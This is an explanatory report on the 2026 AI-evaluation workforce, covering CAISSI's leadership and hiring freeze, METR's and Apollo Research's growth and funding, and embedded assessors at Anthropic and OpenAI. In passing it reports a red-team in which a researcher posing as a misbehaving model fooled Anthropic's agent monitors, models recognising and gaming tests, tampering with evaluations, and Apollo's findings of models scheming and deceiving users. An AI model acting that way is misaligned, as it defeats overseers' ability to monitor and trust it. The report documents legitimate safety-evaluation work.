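In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI. It replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he actually started. Mitchell's sources said the department changed its mind while he was still completing the formalities of joining, and her article no longer says that he would leave CAISI, as an earlier version did. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.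 ABC News describes him as hired and then fired.

The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, but the political background makes SAN's explanation plausible. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). This put CAISI's parent department in open dispute with one of the companies whose models CAISI tested.

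The reason Burns lost the job matters more for recruitment than the exact date. Few people outside the developers have tested frontier models, and Burns came from two of those developers. Other candidates with a similar history could reasonably wonder whether their last employer would count against them.

Chris Fall, who replaced him, was a politically safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reports that Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, though in April the department had announced Fall as the next director without describing the role as interim. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head.

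The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, more than three months later, ABC News reported that there still wasn't one. Raman was also running all of NIST.

### CAISSI and the hiring stop

Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The institute, then called CAISI, therefore took its third name, CAISSI, and its documents now refer to "SI systems" and "SI agents". Its mandate still covers voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessments of foreign models, and help with standards.

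NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, is the clearest public account of how the institute organises its work. It lists six teams and describes them as small, but doesn't give their sizes. Five do technical work and one manages partnerships.

| Team | Main work | Earlier vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Red-teaming AI agents and writing security guidance | Research engineer or scientist |
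| Applied Systems | Measuring how AI performs in real use | Research scientist |
| Chem/Bio | Testing chemical and biological capabilities | Evaluator of biological models |
| Cyber | Testing how well models find and exploit software flaws | Senior offensive hacking specialist |
| Frontier Assessment | Comparing American and foreign models, and testing models before release | Member of Technical Staff |
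| Partnerships | Managing agreements and developing guidelines | None identified |

On 19 November 2026, every team still had a notice that it "is not hiring at this time", and the latest recruitment item on NIST's list of CAISI news was the vacancy from December 2025. One route into the institute remained open, as Applied Systems still took part in a National Academies research associateship programme with rounds in February and August.

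The date hiring stopped is uncertain. NIST also updated its *Super intelligence* topic page on 30 September, which suggests that staff were replacing the old terminology across the website that day. The notices may already have been months old.

NIST also does not explain why CAISI stopped advertising jobs. CAISI may have filled the posts it advertised in February and spent its allocation, in which case its teams might be larger than they were a year earlier. An acting director might prefer to leave appointments to a permanent director, or the White House might have wanted to settle who controlled the institute first. ABC News reports that people have left the institute. If it hired no replacements after posting the notices, its staff must have shrunk since then.

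A shortage of applicants is a less likely explanation, because an employer that can't find suitable people usually keeps advertising. Pay, procedure and citizenship all make it harder for CAISSI to recruit, but by autumn 2026 something else, most likely money or leadership, was preventing it from trying.

### Closer to the White House

White House officials had begun to share control of the institute well before its name changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report in The Information that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly in April. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

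By November, the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former government officials cited in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Officially, the institute still reports to NIST's director.

Critics fear that political appointees could undermine the institute's independence by altering or suppressing findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The order to stop publishing reports supports this concern, because the institute can't easily show that its results are unaltered if the public never sees them. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

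Others think that moving the institute closer to the president might bring it prominence, and perhaps funding. The British taskforce hired quickly in 2023 with the prime minister's backing, and Kratsios had publicly favoured more resources for CAISI three months before the reported move. But so far the White House has taken more control without any announced increase in the institute's budget, and the institute has continued to turn applicants away on its careers page.

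The two readings can both be true, since the White House could give CAISSI more money and staff while also deciding which findings to release. That would help employment in the field but hurt anyone outside government who relied on the results.

White House support has also proved unstable. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. In November, the White House fired Cairncross after a series of technology outages (AFP, *White House fires cybersecurity chief after widespread outages*, 2026). He was one of the two people due to supervise the transferred officials, and he lost his job within six weeks of the plan becoming public.

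### The case for $100 million a year

Congress could solve the funding problem without the White House taking closer control. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. He told the July hearing that the institute would eventually need close to $100 million a year because its work was becoming more important as models improved. He cited the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed that week, as proof of urgency. IFP had separately estimated that the AI Action Plan's tasks related to AI readiness would require at least $84 million.

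Support came from both parties. Obernolte offered an amendment that would have raised the figure to $100 million, but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

His caution has some basis. At AISI's rate of spending per employee, $100 million would support about 250 people, while $10 million would support about 50 at most on any reasonable assumption. Hiring 200 more qualified American citizens at federal salaries would take years. Some of the money could go to computing and outside contractors instead, which would produce tests sooner but create fewer government jobs.

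A larger budget also would not by itself raise the maximum a tester can earn, though it would pay for more posts on the present terms. The bill might help recruitment mainly by making the institute more secure, since a new administration would find it harder to rename, cut or move an institute that exists in law with its own funding than one that a commerce secretary can reorganise. CAISSI would still depend on Congress to appropriate the money each year.

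## METR

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, can offer salaries close to those of AI developers and sponsor visas for foreign researchers, while CAISSI has struggled to recruit. CAISSI has public money, but METR's size depends mainly on donors. METR also has no legal right to see a model, so much of its work depends on companies agreeing to it.

### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes started the group in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. She had previously helped OpenAI develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. ARC Evals worked informally with Anthropic and OpenAI in its first year, and METR now describes the results as the first independent safety evaluations. Emma Abele joined as chief of staff in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.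 She did much of the work of growing and managing the team, according to METR's *Emma Abele*.

According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC in the coming months, and on 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit named METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It described its time at ARC as an incubation period.

A week after the September announcement, ARC Evals published an explanation of responsible scaling policies, the type of safety framework Anthropic adopted that month, and argued that they were a promising way to reduce catastrophic risks. The group was therefore both doing tests and promoting the rules that gave developers a reason to employ testers.

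### Staff numbers

METR's staff numbers have to come from job advertisements and team pages, which do not all count the same people.

| Date | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | Barnes, at the start |
| Summer 2024 | about 20 | Whole organisation |
| Autumn 2024 | about 20 | Whole organisation, in identical wording |
| August 2025 | about 5 | Operations staff only |
| November 2026 | 25 to 27 technical, 6 or 7 operations | Team page, not counting leadership and policy staff |

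The two figures for 2024 come from METR's advertisements for a *Head of People* and a *Technical Recruiter*, which are undated but seem to be from that year. METR used the same introduction in both, so the second "about 20" may have been copied from the first. The ranges for 2026 come from two slightly different versions of the team page. One lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, and the other lists 27 and 6.

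The longer list has 33 names. Adding Barnes, the chief executive, and Chris Painter, the president, makes at least 35 people, or 1.75 times the 2024 figure. Over the 27 months from August 2024 to November 2026:

doubling time = 27 × 0.693 ÷ 0.560 ≈ 33 months

METR's true doubling time is shorter, because it has other leaders and policy staff. If it had ten leaders and policy staff, including Barnes and Painter, the total would be 43 and the doubling time about 24 months. Either way, METR has grown more slowly than AISI, whose technical staff doubled in roughly 14 months.

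In spring 2026, METR hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors as full-time employees, which increased its headcount without adding anyone to the field.

### The vacancies of December 2023

Three weeks after becoming independent, METR advertised four positions. Two were for engineers, one of them a team leader, to build the software in which AI agents attempt test tasks. A "human data lead" would recruit and manage skilled contractors to give feedback on the agents' behavior, because METR considered good feedback a key bottleneck to improving their performance. Research assistants would design tasks, try out different agent designs and review the results.

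METR was still building its evaluation tools when it advertised these jobs. It was also short of tasks, and ten days earlier it had offered outsiders bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and working versions.

The research assistant job also served as a long trial. Many of the assistants METR had taken on earlier in 2023 were by then full-time researchers, and METR said the arrangement had helped both sides decide whether to continue. It offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate, which suggests that it relied heavily on personal networks.

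### The 2024 round

In May 2024 METR was looking for machine-learning engineers and researchers for a new project to test whether AI models could do AI research and development. It was still looking in June, according to posts listed in LessWrong's *METR (org)*. METR needed people who could do AI research themselves to design a fair test of it, and AI developers wanted the same people.

The other vacancies did not involve testing. The head of people would run recruitment, pay and staff development, with one or two staff including the existing HR manager. METR's first requirement was that the head of people "consistently meet our ambitious staffing goals". The technical recruiter, METR's first dedicated recruiter, would handle hiring for research, engineering, policy and operations. METR's *Head of Operations* describes a third post, which would involve managing one or two full-time staff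 at first, plus contractors.

An organisation of about 20 people doesn't need a full-time recruiter unless it expects to grow. But METR may not have wanted to fill all of these roles at once. It would accept a part-time recruiter and offered wider personnel duties over time, so the post could have been a substitute after METR failed to find a head of people.

### "Investing heavily in hiring"

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February stated that the organisation was "currently investing heavily in hiring". METR was also starting two difficult lines of research. The first was propensity evaluation, which tests whether a model would take a catastrophic action in practice. Models often recognise a test and behave better during it, so METR was considering highly realistic simulations and ways to detect when a model was reasoning about being tested. The second examined whether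 models could tamper with their own evaluations.

The advertisements that followed in March were mostly for people to run tests reliably. METR (2026) told applicants for its general technical post that it was recruiting mainly for "evaluation execution", where software engineering and the ability to finish a project mattered more than research science. It also sought a cloud infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience to maintain systems that run many thousands of containers at once (sealed software environments, such as those agents work in). In December 2023, it had asked engineers to imagine a hundred containers. Its capacity to run tests had therefore grown more than tenfold while its staff perhaps doubled, which suggests that most of the growth in testing came from software and computing.

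METR's operations staff had grown as well. METR's *Director of Operations*, a job posting from August 2025, describes a role responsible for about five people covering law, finance, IT, personnel, business operations and recruiting. A job board still listed the post in spring 2026, so METR may have searched for more than six months, or the board may have kept an expired listing. Stephanie Palla, who previously ran operations at a company that handles money transfers for immigrants, has since taken the job, according to METR's page *Stephanie Palla*.

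METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June mentions new staff, including researchers from leading PhD programmes, the converted contractors, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. It does not give the number of hires, so the February statement is better evidence of METR's intentions than of how much it grew that spring.

METR also shortened its selection process. In a general notice first posted in January 2023, it said it hoped to try candidates out for one to four weeks. By December 2026, its *Careers* page described a paid work trial of about two days, after some combination of coding tests, take-home exercises and interviews. METR also warned applicants about people posing as its recruiters.

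The work these people joined had become more regular. METR's list of updates includes eight reviews or tests of a particular company's models or safety systems between March and early November 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. The list omits some evaluations, so the actual increase may be smaller. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that assessing a whole company periodically was more promising than assessing each model at release. Periodic assessments would give its staff steadier work.

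### Who pays for METR

Donors provide most of METR's income. In October 2024, ten months after leaving ARC, METR announced its first institutional-scale funding, which came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. METR also lists as donors Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, several smaller foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

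METR has also received public money from AISI, so the two organisations' budgets overlap. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, but this contract provides only a small part of METR's income.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large numbers of free tokens from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, as METR's *Why donate?* states. In an earlier fundraising appeal, which seems to date from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding.

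In the same appeal, she explained why METR needed so much money for salaries. Developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on training details, and METR can assess those arguments only if its staff keep up with frontier safety research. It therefore had to compete with developers for staff. She called the size of the team the main limit on METR's research, and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. METR staff had earlier thought the bigger obstacle was how much access and information developers were willing to share.

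METR told donors in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year with benefits, that would pay for about twelve researchers and nothing else. In one of those areas, which was new, METR wanted to assess regularly whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It could do this only with the companies' cooperation.

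### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Early in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately.

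Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a broader arrangement in which the company had begun to give a METR team of six nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and has company hardware and office space.

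Anthropic wanted to be accountable for its safety decisions but believed it couldn't publish all the evidence behind them, because some would help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing, would help competitors. An outside evaluator could study the evidence in private and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic wanted evaluators who were experts in how tests go wrong and owned no shares in the company. It also had political reasons to act, because in September it had promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

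METR can publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can require redactions, which it said would be narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this report Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence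 it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

That is hard to reconcile with "narrow" redactions. Anthropic defended them by saying it had removed only confidential information that could speed up other developers. The project had also begun in August, two months before the announcement, and may have had its own terms.

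British MPs tried to see the missing evidence. The chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, and the company's head for the UK and Ireland replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to supply the full report. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

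Nobody outside the two organisations can repeat an analysis of redacted data, so readers of the report have to trust METR's judgement on the central evidence, though METR's right to disclose the redactions lets them know how much they are taking on trust. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her employer had an interest in the matter, since it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

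The arrangement created less work than six full-time jobs. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the November report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. That comes to about 27 person-weeks, or roughly 60% of one person's working year, though it is nine times the effort of the three-week monitoring test.

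For METR, however, six people is a large commitment. If all of them are technical staff, they make up almost a quarter of the technical staff listed on its team page in November. That month, METR and other organisations also agreed to embed assessors at OpenAI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the November report, so METR must ask donors to fund the salaries if it wants to do more of this work without giving up its other research.

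Holding developers' secrets also means more security work. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to the account it used for public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information in either case.

### Does METR take people from other safety work?

Some people in AI safety think METR has taken too much of a small supply of experienced workers. In one online discussion, a critic ranked METR and Apollo Research just behind the big developers as destinations for people in the field. The critic argued that many people had joined Anthropic and OpenAI to work on responsible scaling policies and similar commitments, which had not worked out, and guessed that these people were now very unlikely to leave. The critic thought people had joined METR and Apollo for largely similar reasons.

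A senior METR staff member replied that only two or three of the organization's current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. The staff member said they tracked this when hiring to avoid pulling people away from other good work.

Another critic named 14 people on METR's staff list who had been involved in AI safety for years. They included former OpenAI researchers, people who had studied or worked at academic safety centres, and people who had chosen which safety projects received grants. The critic thought these people would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist.

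The METR employee conceded that the original claim was too broad but defended the narrower one about full-time technical jobs. Several of the 14 had done only summer fellowships or part-time contracts, one had come straight from an undergraduate degree, and others had worked in grantmaking or operations. For comparison, the employee named 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on AI safety elsewhere before joining, many of them for years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

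The critics agreed that METR had taken far fewer technical researchers from other safety jobs than Anthropic had. But they disputed that technical researchers were the ones to count, because they thought the field had a greater shortage of people who could start organisations, manage them or explain the problem to the public. METR's later hiring partly supports this objection, since the chief operating officer and nonprofit founder it recruited in spring 2026 appear to have had those skills. Its technical recruits that spring fit METR's own account better, because the new PhD graduates and existing contractors among them had mostly not left other safety jobs to join.

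The case for ranking METR and Apollo just behind the developers is weaker. Another participant pointed out that AISI is much larger than either, and its technical staff of more than 100 is about four times the number of people listed on METR's team page.

The disagreement is over what METR's employees would otherwise have done. If they would have worked at an AI developer, as Barnes suggested in her fundraising appeal, METR's hiring kept some people in independent work. If they would have joined another small safety nonprofit, METR took staff that nonprofit could have hired. Previous job titles aren't enough to tell which is true, because someone with no earlier job in AI safety might have been about to take one.

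## Apollo Research and other outside evaluators

Apollo Research started a year after METR, with a bigger team and a narrower subject. Its founders wanted to detect deception, also called scheming, in which an AI model appears to share its developers' aims but hides different ones from the people overseeing it. The organisation announced its launch in London on 29 May 2023 and hoped to audit developers' most advanced models (Apollo Research, 2023).

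A model that is good enough at deception could behave well in every test, so Apollo did interpretability research as well as behavioural evaluations. Some staff built the evaluations, and others studied the inner workings of models in the hope of detecting deception there.

### The founding team and its first grants

Marius Hobbhahn became chief executive, Lee Sharkey ran strategy and Chris Akin ran operations. In mid-2023 the team consisted of Akin and six technical staff, according to *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research's funding application on Manifund, a website where donors discuss grants in public.

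Apollo's largest early grant was $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, recorded in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). Apollo had about $500,000 more from a second institutional funder and less than $200,000 from everyone else. It estimated that this money would pay the existing team for about a year. On Manifund, it asked for roughly $600,000 to hire three more people, each of whom would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year including benefits, visas and computing. Two of the site's grantmakers, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, contributed a combined $300,000, enough for one or two of the three hires.

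Hubinger still worried that Apollo might expand too quickly. He also thought a small outsider might struggle to get access to the newest models, in which case its recruits might have done more good working on safety at a developer. Apollo replied that it could pause after one hiring round, but that hiring quickly later would be hard because a round took about three months from advertisement to first day. It expected to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it got the funding, and it had 15 by then.

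### Staff numbers

| Date | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 7 | Six technical staff and the head of operations |
| May 2024 | 15 | Full-time equivalents |
| December 2024 | up to 20 | Estimate: five hires in six months, if nobody left |
| July 2026 | 36 | People named on the team page, 27 of them technical |

Apollo Research grew from seven to 15 people in about eight months (Apollo Research, 2024), a doubling time of just over seven months. Growth then slowed, with staff rising from 15 in May 2024 to 36 in July 2026. That is a factor of 2.4 and a doubling time of about 21 months, which is slower than the growth of AISI's technical staff and probably a little faster than METR's growth.

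The last figure is a count of the names on Apollo Research's team page, excluding the board and advisers. It roughly agrees with an Apollo Research recruitment notice from the same year, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, which gives about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe, with an office in San Francisco just starting.

Apollo Research had a good deal of turnover as it grew. Its first hiring notice, in 2023, named eight members of the team, and only three of them (Hobbhahn, Akin and the evaluator Jérémy Scheurer) were still on the page three years later. The page no longer listed an interpretability team or any of the three people who had led or advised the interpretability work. Apollo must therefore have hired more than 21 people to grow from 15 to 36.

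The number of evaluators grew much less than the organisation did. Apollo Research listed an evaluations team of six in an undated early vacancy, and a team of eight in one from about the start of 2026, which also listed a separate group of software engineers. Some of those engineers built the evaluators' tools, so eight is probably too low a count of the people working on evaluations. Counting all 27 technical staff would be too high, because by July 2026 some of them were building a commercial product.

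### What came before each hiring round

Grants paid for Apollo's first hiring round, in the summer of 2023. Depending on funding, Apollo hoped to make two to four offers to evaluators and one to three to interpretability researchers, with start dates between September and November.

For the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the person it was working for. AISI contracted Apollo to develop deception evaluations, and OpenAI had it red-team a service that lets customers fine-tune a model for their own needs before the service launched. By May 2024, Apollo had two commercial contracts and seven philanthropic funders.

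Apollo's next publicly visible hiring round came after its best-known result. Late in 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published a paper showing that several frontier models could scheme in experiments when the situation gave them a reason to. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes growing partnerships with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo's advertisement for evaluators, *Evals Member Of The Technical Staff*, closed on 12 January 2025, weeks after the paper came out.

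Apollo and OpenAI then worked together on training models not to scheme, and OpenAI renewed the partnership in 2025. In the autumn, Apollo advertised for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* to test unreleased models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In December, it also sought an evaluations engineer to run a campaign "every couple of weeks" on models from the big developers.

That last post is the best evidence that developers' releases created jobs at Apollo, since nobody needs a full-time engineer for such campaigns unless models keep arriving. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* gives an incomplete list of seven models, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, whose published safety documents include Apollo's tests. The link between releases and hiring is weaker for the earlier rounds, because Apollo had wanted more staff from its first months but lacked the money.

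### From nonprofit to company

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits and take investment but has a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The Manifund application had mentioned the plan in 2023. The venture firm 50Y led the first round of investment, in which investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take.

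The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It also reserved a board seat for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an adviser to Apollo since 2024, took the seat. The board has three seats, and a second will be reserved only if it grows to six.

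Investors' money paid for a different kind of growth at Apollo, which built Watcher, software that monitors companies' AI coding agents and blocks harmful actions. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo planned to expand its San Francisco office from three people to ten or more by the end of the year and to open a Washington office in June to work on policy.

In the same update, Apollo ranked evaluations second among its scheming team's research priorities. It reasoned that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, so it put first the study of how scheming might arise as training changes. It still called evaluation campaigns central to that research. Later in 2026, Apollo advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and an engineer to work with customers, all for Watcher. It also advertised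 for monitoring researchers and security staff. Several of these jobs did not involve evaluating frontier models.

### Grants, contracts and investors

Apollo has depended on grants, contracts and investors at different times, so its history is a fair guide to how each affects recruitment.

A grant arrives as a lump sum, often for a year or two, and the evaluator hires until the money runs low. In 2023 Apollo said it could hardly plan with less than ten months of funding, and that experienced people were reluctant to join. A year later it reported losing candidates to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly or match the salaries they expected. In late 2024 it had about nine months of funds, and its leaders were still spending much of their time on fundraising instead of research and management. But grants also let evaluators choose what to study. Apollo could hire people to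 study deception in 2023, before any developer was known to be paying it for that work.

Evaluators that work under contract have to hire around their customers' schedules. Because work can arrive in bursts, they have reason to automate and to favour people who can run a reliable test at short notice. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had to test particular models. METR had two weeks with one of OpenAI's coding models in November 2025, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator cannot recruit and train someone in a week, so it has to employ enough people beforehand or run a smaller test.

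An evaluator with investors can hire before its income covers the salaries, and can offer shares to candidates who would otherwise join a developer. But investors expect the company to become much larger, which is easier to do by selling the same software to many customers than by selling evaluations to a few developers. Within months of the investment, Apollo's vacancies had shifted toward software products.

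Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, including deception, manipulation and risks to children, and builds free tools for doing so. Goodfire is an interpretability company with its own platform for analysing models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

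### When a developer pays its tester

A developer that pays for a test can hire someone else next time, which gives even an honest tester a reason to word a finding gently or leave an awkward result for a later project. Marcus Abramovitch, who supported Apollo's Manifund application in 2023, had already said he would rather it became a nonprofit than a business selling audits and red-teaming. By 2024 Apollo was earning some of its income from contracts with governments and frontier developers.

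Apollo's product, Watcher, is a further complication. It supervises coding agents, and Apollo has also tested, by attacking them, the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use for the same purpose. Apollo might be too lenient about developers' monitoring because it wants to keep them as partners, or too harsh about monitoring in general because it wants to sell Watcher. The worry about harshness is weaker because Apollo publishes its monitoring research for developers to use, and the mission director role exists partly to address the risk of leniency.

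Refusing fees only partly solves the problem, because a developer can also attach conditions to the use of its models. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of its report and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

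### Why evaluators wanted to work inside developers

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed developers about safety, that it had given METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs early versions of its o3 model as well as near-final ones. This access came earlier than usual, but still late in the model's development.

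Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the breach at Hugging Face in July, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst outcomes, such as a model interfering with its successor's training, could also happen inside a company long before release. The danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by prompting a model. Tests are also less reliable when models recognise them and change their behaviour.

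The argument is strong, but Apollo stood to gain from it because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the piece. By October, Apollo was winding down its separate attacks on developers' monitors, according to its *AI Agent Monitoring*, and planned to examine monitoring mainly from inside the companies.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for the evaluators' work, and that the company wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

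On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. They examine alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use by OpenAI's staff. The work is meant to complement OpenAI's own safety cases.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers |
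| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts, safety case documents |

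OpenAI also had a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, of its monitoring.

In its assignment, Apollo looks for evidence against four claims that OpenAI would need to be true: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring such behaviour out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo has committed six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work on it full time, that is two person-years of work. They make up more than a fifth of the technical staff Apollo listed in July.

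Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be useful, but it should not carry the same weight as an independent public assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for publication in unusual detail. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals seriously affected its conclusions. It can't publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI, even though its staff will examine at least one. The complete findings, including evidence the public can't see, go to the Safety and Security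 Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect.

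OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", a custom from computer security in which a researcher gives a company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The delay makes sense for a security hole in a research network, but less so for a finding about a model's character, because OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time the report is public.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve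 OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx's practical objection is that employees tell outsiders about things the outsiders have failed to ask about.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI's limits were a choice that not every developer would make. Still, OpenAI admitted assessors voluntarily, and the terms give Transluce more control over what it says than METR had in June.

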